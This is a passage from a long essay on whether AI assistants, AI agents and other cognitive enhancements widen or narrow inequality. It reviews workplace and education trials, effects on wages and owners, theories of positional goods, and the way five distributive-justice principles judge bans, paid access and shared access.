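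The researchers think the software had learned the habits of the best agents and passed them on, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. That is weaker evidence than random assignment, since a company may choose who goes first. The data also came from one firm and didn't include wages.

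Other trials within a single profession also found larger gains among weaker or less experienced workers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants from the weaker half improved by about 43% and those from the stronger half by 17%, according to Cruces and colleagues. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

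These trials compared people who did the same job or, in Noy and Zhang's case, were all college-educated, so they couldn't show whether AI narrows the much larger gaps between people with different amounts of schooling. To find out, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Some had at most a high-school diploma and less than half of a further degree, and the others had completed more than half of one. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources, and wrote a reply diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

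In an exercise that took 21 minutes on average, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without the AI assistant. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. In the chat logs, more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work better, which may explain why some of the gap remained. An employer who requires a degree would never see what less educated applicants could do with the same assistant.

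The newest of the large workplace trials shows that a gap between workers can also narrow because the best ones do worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave some customer-service agents an AI assistant that diagnosed each customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial gained most in speed and ratings. The top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the best of them used the assistant, they stayed away from each chat for longer and took longer to answer.

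Customers' higher ratings may also overstate how much they benefited. Across all agents, the assistant did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem, so the average customer had a quicker and more pleasant chat but not a better solution.

### Advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

A support agent only has to decide whether to send a suggested reply, while someone who asks an AI how to run a business has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI business advice on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran small farms, restaurants, clothes shops and similar businesses, as described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half could consult a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the other half got business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then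 asked both groups several times about their revenue and profit.

On average, the assistant had no significant effect. But businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, and those that had been doing well did over 15% better, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. The evidence for the loss is stronger. If the assistant had no effect, a loss this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and a gain this large about 7% of the time. The training guides may also have helped weak businesses in the comparison group, which could explain part of the loss.

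The final version of the study found that strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost money without solving the underlying problem. The stronger ones tended to choose advice that suited their own business, such as renting out new gaming accessories. An early version had suggested that weaker entrepreneurs asked about harder problems, and Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, still gives that explanation.

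More than half of the entrepreneurs had finished college, so "weaker" here doesn't mean less educated. The trial relied on owners' own reports of their accounts and ended after a few months. Its great advantage is that it measured income. An entrepreneur keeps any extra profit, while an employee's extra output may never raise their pay.

Studies of other open-ended work have found similar results. In a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues describe, AI helped the stronger debaters more. They also cite an observational study of more than 160,000 software developers, in which the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. This conflicts with the randomised trials of coding assistants but does not refute them, because the developers in the study chose whether to use AI.

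### Learning with AI, and losing it

An AI tutor could reduce inequality for longer than an AI assistant if pupils kept what they learned after losing access to it, but Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found no lasting advantage in a short trial published in 2025. Over a few class sessions, nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils practised mathematics with their notes alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. In an exam taken afterwards without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with notes alone, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the notes-only group.

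World Bank researchers got a better result in Nigeria in 2024 with a six-week after-school programme. Secondary pupils learned English with Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. Pupils in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils outside it. The researchers estimated that the improvement in English, AI knowledge and digital skills was equal to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional hours and the teachers. Pupils at every starting level gained, though girls and pupils who already had better marks gained most. A free programme like this could raise everyone's attainment and still widen the gap between strong and weak pupils.

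For adults, the gains depend largely on how they use the tool. After the Argentine exercise, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked participants about the business problem again. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who hadn't, but were still 0.200 behind more educated users. Intensive use led to much better answers later only when the person had also worked hard on the task. In the call-centre study, agents who had closely followed the assistant's suggestions stayed more productive than before they had it, even when a software failure cut off their access.

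Imas describes an experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn a new programming library, some with AI help and some without. Those who handed most of the work to the AI scored below 40% on a later test. Those who asked the AI for explanations or checked its answers scored about as well as those without it. If people with less time or worse schooling are more likely to hand over the work, AI would widen differences in skill while narrowing differences in finished work, but none of these trials tested that.

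### AI agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier economic studies tested tools that complete a user's text or answer questions, not agents. Agents are now the most valuable part of a paid subscription, so they matter more to inequality than the chatbots of 2023.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. Teams of one person and one agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text. This average doesn't show whether the weaker or the stronger advertisers gained more.

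*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) tested an agent with professional robotics developers on two days in a company. Developers using the agent didn't complete more tasks, work faster or write programs that worked better, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. The gap in quality and readability between code written with and without the agent shrank from the first day to the second, which suggests that practice helped. The agent matched or beat unaided work on both days in only one task, where the code was highly repetitive and the developers could specify exactly what they wanted.

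Experience with the work doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, reports that a follow-up ran into trouble because too many developers refused to work without AI.

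The largest body of evidence on agents comes from records of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as a passed test. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

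Knowledge of the task mattered much more than a background in programming. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to follow.

Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and estimated value, but it couldn't randomly assign knowledge to people. The same type of software judged both the user's expertise and the outcome, so users who explained themselves clearly may have scored higher on both. Two other sources are consistent with Anthropic's finding. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that in a study of the programming tool Cursor, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas less experienced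 developers had accepted more from older autocomplete tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that senior engineers at Microsoft were more likely than mid-level ones to try a new coding agent, and junior engineers were less likely. However, accepting code or trying a tool doesn't show that a developer gained from it.

### Who supplies the judgment

One explanation fits most of these results. If the software can already do most of a task, it gives weaker performers what they lack and adds little for stronger ones, as with the call-centre assistant. People with better judgment gain more when users have to decide what to ask for and which answers to trust, as in Kenya. Judgment also matters when the model is wrong, because users who can't tell have no reason to reject its answer. On a task in the consulting trial that was just beyond GPT-4's ability, consultants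 who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

The gap narrowed sharply in the Argentine exercise, even though people had to diagnose a problem and propose a solution. This may be because the exercise contained all the information needed to solve the problem, which the assistant could use. The assistant in Kenya had only what an owner typed into WhatsApp, and no other information about the street, the customers or the competitor next door. The effect on the gap may therefore depend more on how much of the relevant knowledge only the user has than on how open-ended the task seems.

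Expertise can also leave little for a tool to add. The slower developers knew their own projects so well that explaining a task to the AI and checking its work could take longer than doing the task themselves. In Anthropic's figures, experts did only a little better than intermediate users, so most of the benefit seems to come from a working knowledge of the subject.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants study a technical subject by themselves with either ordinary resources or a chatbot. Skill in getting useful answers from the chatbot, and in filtering and checking them, predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little, or even did worse. Giving participants maps of the main concepts reduced the differences between them, which is encouraging because a school or employer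 could easily provide such help.

Better AI could change which workers produce the most. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine, and find that in many cases inequality first falls and then rises as the machine improves. For example, suppose two workers each produce output equal to their writing skill multiplied by their judgment. Dana has 8 for writing and 3 for judgment, so she produces 24, while Sam has 2 and 5 and produces 10. If Sam delegates writing to an AI that writes at level 4, Sam's output rises to 20 and Dana's stays at 24, so the ratio of the higher output to the lower falls from 2.4 to 1.2. With an AI that writes at level 8, Sam produces 40 and Dana still produces 24, so the ratio rises to about 1.7 because Sam has overtaken her.

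If Dana also had the better judgment, the ratio would fall and then level off, because she would still be ahead on the skill that AI couldn't replace. The outcome depends on whether people who are good at the skill AI takes over are also good at the skills that remain. It could change again if AI started to supply the judgment too.

### When unequal access cancels a larger gain

Most trials give the tool to people who would not have used it otherwise, and often show them how to use it. Imas argues that this is why trials tend to find that AI narrows gaps, while studies of ordinary use find that the benefits go to people who are already ahead. A trial can show how much a group would gain from a tool, but the effect on inequality also depends on how many members of each group use it.

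Suppose that workers in a stronger group each produce 100 units a day and workers in a weaker group 60. A tool raises a stronger worker's output by 10% and a weaker worker's by 30%, but 80% of the stronger group have it and only 30% of the weaker group do. Average output rises by 8% (0.8 × 10%) to 108 in the stronger group and by 9% (0.3 × 30%) to 65.4 in the weaker group. The ratio between the two averages falls only from 1.67 to 1.65, even though the tool helps a weaker worker three times as much in percentage terms, and the difference grows from 40 to 42.6.

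| | Stronger group | Weaker group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Everyone has the tool | 110 | 78 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 80% and 30% have it | 108 | 65.4 | 1.65 | 42.6 |
| The stronger group also has a premium version | 116 | 65.4 | 1.77 | 50.6 |

In general, if *a* is the share of a group with access and *g* is the gain for each user, the group's average output is multiplied by 1 + *ag*. The ratio between the groups therefore widens whenever *ag* is larger for the stronger group, which in this example would happen if access in the weaker group fell below about 27%. Keeping the difference at 40 or less is harder, because 8% of 100 is more than 9% of 60. That would require at least 44% of the weaker group to have access.

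The last row shows the effect of a premium version that doubles the stronger group's gain from 10% to 20%. The ratio rises to 1.77, compared with 1.67 if nobody had the tool. To bring the ratio back to 1.67, 53% of the weaker group would need the basic version, and to bring the difference back to 40, 89% would. A study of over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub suggests that better versions can add this much or more. MIT Sloan reports that autocomplete raised the developers' coding activity by 40%, and that adding two kinds of agent raised the total gain to 180%. The true gain in useful output is probably smaller, because much of the extra activity didn't lead to more finished products and the developers had chosen their own tools.

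The averages also don't show a new gap within the weaker group, where 30% of workers now produce 78 and the rest still produce 60. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group gains the same amount. If the people who would gain most from a tool get it first, low access lowers the group's average by less than the formula would give.

### Brain signals, stimulation and stimulants

Some people gain nothing from a brain-computer interface (BCI) because the software can't read their brain signals well enough. Researchers call this "BCI illiteracy", and a common estimate is that it affects 15% to 30% of people who try an EEG-based BCI. The name is misleading because it blames the user for a problem that may be anatomical. The cortex folds differently in each person, and some folds point the electrical signal away from the electrodes.

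The share of people who fail to control a brain-computer interface (BCI) depends on the system. In 2003 Christoph Guger and colleagues tested 99 visitors to an exhibition in Austria on a device that responds to imagined movements. After less than half an hour, about 93% could choose between two options with more than 60% accuracy. But guessing gives 50%, and a device that is wrong four times in ten is of little use. In 2009 Guger's team tested 81 people on a system that flashes letters and detects the brain's response to the one the user is looking for. After a few minutes of training, 73% spelled a word without any mistakes. So a person who can't use one kind of BCI may do well with another. Carmen Vidaurre and Benjamin Blankertz found in 2010 that software that adapted while people were learning gave control to some who had previously failed.

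There is little reason to expect wealthier people to have more readable brain signals, so differences in readability would mostly create a new inequality unrelated to existing ones. Race is a clear exception, because EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp and work less well through thick, tightly curled hair, which puts many Black users at a disadvantage. Poor readings could affect even people who never wanted a headset, as Erler and Müller warn that employers might reward or punish workers based on misleading brain data.

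The evidence on drugs suggests that weaker performers gain most. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, report that people with low working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tend to improve on stimulants, while those with high working memory stay the same or get worse. The usual explanation is that performance follows an upside-down U, rising with the level of certain chemical messengers in the brain until it reaches a peak, then falling. A drug that raises the level therefore helps someone below the peak but worsens the performance of someone already there.

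Some of the larger gain among low performers may be a statistical illusion. In many studies, the same people take a test once with the drug and once with a placebo. Researchers then define low performers as those who did badly on the placebo. Some of them had a bad day and would have done better on the other test without any drug. The effects are modest and vary with the task. Modafinil clearly helps people who haven't slept, but results for rested people are mixed. Maslen and colleagues found no studies of long-term use by healthy people.

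Evidence on electrical stimulation is more contradictory. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a device passes a weak current through the scalp. Two studies from 2012 found benefits in different groups. Philip Tseng and colleagues found that tDCS improved visual memory only in people who had performed badly, while Marian Berryhill and Kevin Jones found that it improved working memory only in older adults with more education. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on the thinking of healthy people. In *tDCS for Memory Enhancement*, Voarino, Dubljević and Racine (2017) put the price of a device at about $80, so cost would exclude few people in rich countries. They also point out that worries about unfair distribution assume that the device works and that many people use it. With effects so uncertain, the devices are unlikely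 to narrow or widen any gap by much.

### Pay, and the owners of AI

Narrower differences in output need not lead to narrower differences in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only about 5% of productivity gains in Denmark reached workers' pay. Suppose one worker earns 100 and another earns 60, and AI raises their output by 10% and 30% respectively. At the Danish rate, their pay rises to 100.50 and 60.90. The difference falls from 40 to 39.60, and almost all of the extra output benefits somebody else.

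Workers who sell directly to customers feel the effects sooner, and AI doesn't always raise their income. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Writers and others whose work the chatbot could do got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month than other freelancers. A better record didn't protect freelancers, and the strongest may have lost more than the rest. If the strongest lost more across a whole profession, the gap between strong and weak workers would narrow because clients were paying less for skill.

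Trials also compare people doing the same task, but much of the difference in pay is between people who do different tasks. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm where a junior lawyer drafts memos and a partner deals with clients. A trial might find that AI helps the junior more with memos, but AI may also reduce the number of juniors the firm needs. Lichtinger and a co-author found suggestive evidence that predicted gains from AI are larger in occupations that require more expertise. AI could therefore widen gaps between occupations even if it narrows them within each one.

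Pay also depends on how workers are spread across tasks. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model (*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, 2026), productivity suffers most when too few people do an essential task, while wage inequality grows when many workers crowd into a few tasks. Better AI tools can therefore raise productivity while either raising or lowering wage inequality. Wage inequality would rise if, as Loi fears, enhancement pushed displaced workers into a few poorly paid jobs.

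None of the trials measured how much of the gain went to the companies that sell AI or to their shareholders. Evidence on owners in general is indirect. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini compared European regions from 2000 onwards. They found that when AI innovation in a region doubled, the share of income going to workers fell by 0.5% to 1.6%. Most of that innovation came before generative AI, and regions with a lot of it may differ in other ways that affect the result.

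Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang looked at share prices instead. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies whose staff did more work that AI could do had daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than companies whose staff did less of it. Investors apparently expected these companies to profit, but share prices don't show whether they did. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most of any such profit would go to people who were already wealthy, whether or not they used the tools.

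Only about 1% of the studies of well-being that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed dealt with the effects of producing AI, such as insecure work labelling data in poorer countries. More of the studies predicted that AI would raise incomes than lower them, but most of those on inequality predicted that inequality would grow. Both could happen if the gains went mainly to highly paid workers and to owners.

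## When one person's advantage harms another

Paid enhancement could leave poorer people worse off than they are now, not just further behind, if one person's gain came at another's expense. How often that would happen depends partly on how jobs, exams and markets work. But people who agree on those facts may still disagree about which inequalities are acceptable, because they judge by different principles.

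### What makes an advantage positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, but philosophers mostly follow the account in Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). Brighouse and Swift stress that having less of such a good than other people reduces the absolute value of what one has. Someone who falls down a ranking may lose a job and income as well as pride.

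Many goods are only partly positional. An AI tutor, for example, may raise a student's class rank and also teach them chemistry, but only the gain in rank makes anyone else worse off. In *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a blog post about an early version of the paper, Brighouse accepted that unequal distribution of such goods can leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall.

Brighouse and Swift treat some goods as positional even though few people think of them as competitive, as Freiman (2014) explains in *Priority and Position*. Education is openly competitive when people use it to get a job. Health is less obviously competitive, but a healthier applicant can work longer and harder than a rival. Wealth may be positional even when nobody is competing, if people who have much less than those around them lose self-respect or can't join in social life.

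Enhancements could be positional in all these ways. A headband that improved exam results would give an openly competitive advantage, while a drug that cut the need for sleep would give a hidden one, as good health does. Smart glasses could become positional without any competition if a group of friends arranged everything through them and left out a friend who had none.

### A job contest, a drug discovery and a conversation

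Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, imagines ten candidates competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the seventh-ranked candidate buys an enhancement and rises to second, the candidate who was third drops to fourth and misses out on a job, despite being no less able than before. The winner's gain and the loser's loss roughly cancel out, so the net benefit is any extra work the enhanced person does, which helps the employer and its customers. If all ten buy the same enhancement, the same three people get the jobs as before, but all ten have paid for the enhancement.

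People might all buy an enhancement even if that leaves everyone worse off. Bognar (2012) shows why in *Enhancement and Equality*, using a treatment that makes children grow taller. Taller people tend to earn more, but that advantage would disappear if everyone were tall. Suppose two couples are deciding whether to use the treatment. If neither does, the result is worth 1 to each couple. If only one does, that couple gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both do, each gets 0, because both have paid and neither child is taller than the other. Each couple does better by using the treatment, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bognar adds that such a race also increases inequality, because the same cost is a heavier loss to a poorer family.

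Inequality can grow between people who start out equal. In another of Bognar's games, two people each get ½ if neither uses an enhancement. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets ½(1 − *c*), where *c* is the harm to society from widespread use, such as fiercer competition or weaker solidarity. When *c* is between 0 and 1, both people enhance and both end up with less than ½. When *c* is 2, both would get −½, so each wants to enhance only if the other doesn't. In a large population, the share who enhance settles at 1/*c*, which is half if *c* is 2 and a quarter if *c* is 4. Bognar expects people who are already advantaged to be the ones who enhance, since they can best bear the risk. But he assumes that when only one person enhances, that person gains exactly what the other loses. The game therefore describes a purely positional enhancement and doesn't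 show that any real one is like that.

A drug discovery is less positional, because patients benefit whoever makes it. Suppose a laboratory would have taken six years to find a new drug, but its enhanced researchers find it in three. If a rival would have found it in five, patients get the drug two years earlier and the rival loses the patent. If the rival would have found it in three years and one month, patients gain only a month, but the rival still loses the whole patent. Enhancement is therefore more positional when a rival is close to making the same discovery.

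In a conversation, one person's enhancement usually helps the other. If a doctor wears glasses that translate a patient's speech, the patient benefits without owning a pair. But in a salary negotiation, an earpiece that alerted the employer when an applicant was bluffing would help the employer and harm the applicant.

People would use many enhancements in all three kinds of situation. Bognar accepts Buchanan's point that an enhancement can become more useful as more people get it, but replies that its positional harm could still outweigh this benefit. He thinks nobody can know in advance which effect will be larger, especially for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

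### Whether holding back the leaders helps the rest

Brighouse and Swift argue that taking some of a positional good away from those who have the most of it benefits those who have less, at least in one respect. If one applicant's extra schooling makes another's worth less, then reducing the first applicant's schooling should make the second's worth more. This would give people who care about the poor but not about equality a reason to limit what the rich can buy.

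Tyssedal thinks this is a mistake. In his example, if the differences in education between ten candidates narrow but their ranking stays the same, the same three get the jobs. If all ten are equally educated, employers have to choose in some other way, which may favour the same people. Following Hirsch, he sees the underlying problem as the more or less fixed supply of good jobs.

The example assumes that employers rank candidates perfectly. When they make mistakes, the size of a lead matters as well as the order. Suppose that two people compete for one job, that one is 15 points better on an IQ-like scale, and that each person's performance on the day varies around their true level with a standard deviation of 15 points. The weaker candidate wins about 24% of the time. If the lead shrinks to 5 points, the weaker candidate wins about 41% of the time. Limiting the stronger candidate's advantage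 does help the weaker one in this case, but it reduces the stronger one's chance by the same amount because there is only one job.

The number of jobs can change too. Freiman imagines a limit on education that opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others that they would have got. Limiting enhancement would backfire in the same way if enhanced people started businesses that hired many others. He accepts that growth may be too small or too slow to help people when they need it, and in those cases he calls a good "positional in practice". A tool that creates plenty of jobs over twenty years could still be positional in practice for someone who needs a job this year. Freiman expects growth to help the worse-off more than limits would, but he supports this with arguments rather than measurements.

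He makes a related argument about private schooling in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*. Capping what rich parents spend would not stop them from favouring their own children, and he thinks it would keep some of that money from benefiting poorer children. Cass, another philosopher, finds problems with the case for equal shares of education and wealth, but thinks a version of it works for people's status as citizens. That version would apply less to exam results than to the enhanced ruling class that Fukuyama feared.

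### Five principles

Judging whether a policy is fair requires a moral principle as well as knowledge of who gains and who loses. Five such principles are common in this debate.

Strict equality requires that everyone have the same level of material goods and services. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, is that everyone could be better off with some inequality, since people tend to produce more when they can earn more by doing so. Supporters also have to decide when people's shares should be equal. A "starting-gate" version would give every 18-year-old the same budget for AI tools and accept any inequality that followed, while a more demanding version would equalise incomes every year.

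The philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The principle concerns how much the worst-off have, not how far behind they are. Walsh (2020), in *Distributive justice, equality and the enhancement of human cognition*, asks whether justice might require cognitive enhancement. Under the difference principle it could, if enhancing some people were the best way to help the worst-off. But Rawls gave equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over this principle, so he might have considered an enhancement unjust if it closed careers to people who couldn't buy it, even if it raised the incomes of the poorest.

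On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, helping a badly-off person matters more because of how bad that person's life is, whether or not anyone else has more. Parfit leaves how much more it matters to judgement.

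On Harry Frankfurt's sufficiency view, what matters morally is whether each person has enough. As Chung (2016) describes it in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, enough means a level at which someone can reasonably be content, which may differ between people and doesn't depend on what others have.

Utilitarians look only at the total benefit. In practice they often favour transfers to the poor, because the same amount of money usually does a poor person more good.

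### Three policies for one enhancement

Suppose a government can ban an enhancement, let people buy it, or let people buy it and tax the sales to provide a version for those who can't. As in Parfit's examples, the numbers below stand for how well each person's life goes, and an extra point is an equal benefit to whoever gets it. With a ban, a richer person has 100 and a poorer person has 60. With paid access, the richer person buys the enhancement and has 130, while the poorer person gains from spillovers such as better medicines and has 66. With shared access, the richer person has 118 and the poorer person has 75.

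| | Richer person | Poorer person | Difference | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.67 | 160 |
| Paid access | 130 | 66 | 64 | 1.97 | 196 |
| Shared access | 118 | 75 | 43 | 1.57 | 193 |
| Paid access, if the poorer person also loses a job | 130 | 56 | 74 | 2.32 | 186 |

Strict egalitarians would choose the ban over paid access because both the difference and the ratio are smaller under the ban. Their choice between the ban and shared access depends on whether they measure inequality by the difference, which is smaller under the ban, or by the ratio, which is smaller under shared access.

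The ban is not better than paid access under any of the other four principles, because paid access makes both people better off. Shared access is best under the difference principle because it gives the poorer person 75. Paid access is slightly better than shared access on total benefit, 196 to 193.

The priority view could favor either paid or shared access. Moving from paid to shared access takes 12 points from the richer person and gives the poorer person 9. This is an improvement if a point for the poorer person counts more than about 1.33 times as much as a point for the richer person (12 ÷ 9). On the sufficiency view, the answer depends on how much is enough. If people need 65, both paid and shared access give everyone enough and the ban does not, but if they need 70, only shared access does. Wolbring's argument about a rising standard of normal suggests that the level people need could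 rise as enhancement spreads, for example if employers come to expect it.

### The levelling-down objection

A strict egalitarian who chooses the ban over paid access makes both people worse off, the richer by 30 and the poorer by 6. Most egalitarians would reject that choice, but Parfit's levelling-down objection also applies to them if they think inequality is bad in itself, because they must then accept that removing it is good in at least one way, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster reduced the richer person from 100 to 60 without helping the poorer person. These egalitarians would have to say that the disaster made things better in one way. Parfit's harshest example is blinding everyone who can see, which would remove an inequality without helping people who were already blind.

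The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several, and that the disaster improved equality but did so much harm that it was bad overall. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because he objected to seeing anything good in the disaster at all.

Larry Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* challenges the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone. Many people think it would be bad in one way for the cruellest people to have happier lives than the kindest, even if that harmed nobody. If they can believe this about what people deserve, an egalitarian can believe something similar about equality. Temkin's argument makes the egalitarian position coherent, but it gives people who don't already think inequality is bad in itself little reason to change their minds.

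Egalitarians can also call inequality unjust instead of bad, and say that injustice requires somebody to have acted wrongly. They then have no reason to welcome a disaster. But Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, where everyone in one half has 100 and everyone in the other has 200. Nobody created or maintained this inequality, so these egalitarians can't call it unjust or say that it makes the world worse than one in which everyone has 145.

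### When the poorer person loses a job

Bognar thinks even people who reject levelling down should worry about enhancement, because inequality can directly harm those who are behind. Suppose paid access lets the richer person win a job that the poorer person would otherwise have got, as McGill and colleagues feared in their example of a job interview. Suppose also that the poorer person keeps the job under shared access, where both have the enhancement. With paid access, the poorer person then loses 10 and has 56, which is 4 less than with the ban. The richer person's 130 already includes the value of the job.

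The ban no longer levels down compared with paid access, because it now protects the poorer person. If 65 counts as enough on the sufficiency view, the rankings change as follows.

| Principle | Without the job loss, best to worst | With the job loss, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality (by difference) | Ban, shared, paid | Ban, shared, paid |
| Difference principle | Shared, paid, ban | Shared, ban, paid |
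| Priority view | Shared or paid, then ban | Shared, then usually paid, then ban |
| Sufficiency view | Shared and paid tied, then ban | Shared, then ban and paid tied |
| Total benefit | Paid, shared, ban | Shared, paid, ban |

On the priority view, the ban beats paid access only if the poorer person's loss of 4 matters more than the richer person's gain of 30. Each point would have to count more than 7.5 times as much for the poorer person, which is a very strong priority. The difference principle is stricter because only the worst-off person's position counts. None of the five principles now favours paid access over shared access. The example assumes that a ban would work, which Veit doubts.

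### What evidence could settle

Shared access produces more total benefit than paid access if the poorer person's loss exceeds 3. Paid access leaves the poorer person worse off than a ban if the loss exceeds 6, but a ban produces more total benefit than paid access only if the loss exceeds 36.

Ordinary trials don't measure such losses. Suppose that half of workers use an enhancement that raises their earnings from 100 to 105 and lowers everyone else's from 100 to 95, because the users have taken the better jobs. A trial that compared the two groups would show a gain of 10, although average earnings hadn't changed. The more positional an enhancement is, the more a simple comparison would overstate its overall benefit.

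Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the share of people who get the enhancement from place to place. The economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues studied a French programme that helped educated young people find work, randomly varying the share of eligible jobseekers it covered across 235 areas. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of jobseekers outside it, especially where work was scarce. A similar experiment with an AI assistant could vary the share of graduates who get it from city to city and follow those without it as closely as those with it.

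Researchers could also compare what one user gains alone with the average gain in a region where everyone has the enhancement. If a lone user's earnings rose by 4%, but average earnings rose by 1% when everyone had it, roughly three-quarters of the lone user's gain would be positional.

Surveys can measure how much people care about rank. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) used a choice experiment with a random sample of Swedes and found that they cared a great deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and the safety of their cars compared. A similar survey could ask about memory or concentration, but it would be a poor measure of the harm done in competition for jobs, because someone may lose a job to an enhanced rival without caring about rank.

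### What evidence can't settle

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. In their review of electrical brain stimulation for healthy children, Schuijer, de Jong and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty about whether the technique is safe and effective from disagreement about whether its effects are desirable and its risks acceptable. Better studies could reduce the uncertainty, but parents who agreed about every effect could still disagree about how to weigh higher marks against a child's freedom from pressure.

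Suppose two ministers accept every number in the example without the job loss. One thinks a point counts for 1.2 times as much when it goes to the poorer person, and the other thinks 1.5 times. The first should choose paid access, because the poorer person's gain of 9 points from shared access is worth 10.8, less than the 12 points the richer person would lose. The second should choose shared access, because the same gain is worth 13.5.

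People also disagree about which inequalities matter. Those who think inequality is bad in itself will probably object to a gap in AI use between Denmark and Malawi even if neither country affects the other. People who think inequality is unjust only within a community won't object, although they may still want to help Malawians because Malawians are poor.

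## Proposals to ban, subsidise or share out enhancement

Philosophers, governments and companies have proposed policies ranging from banning enhancement for everyone to leaving the market alone and paying for people who can't afford it. Unlike the two ministers' choices in the last example, these policies may not work as planned, because people evade bans, subsidies run out, and a free version may be worse than the one rich people buy.

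### Banning enhancement for everyone

A general ban makes the most sense for an enhancement that is almost entirely positional. If parents pay to make their children taller only because other parents do, as in Bognar's game, a ban would spare families the expense and medical risk without changing anyone's rank.

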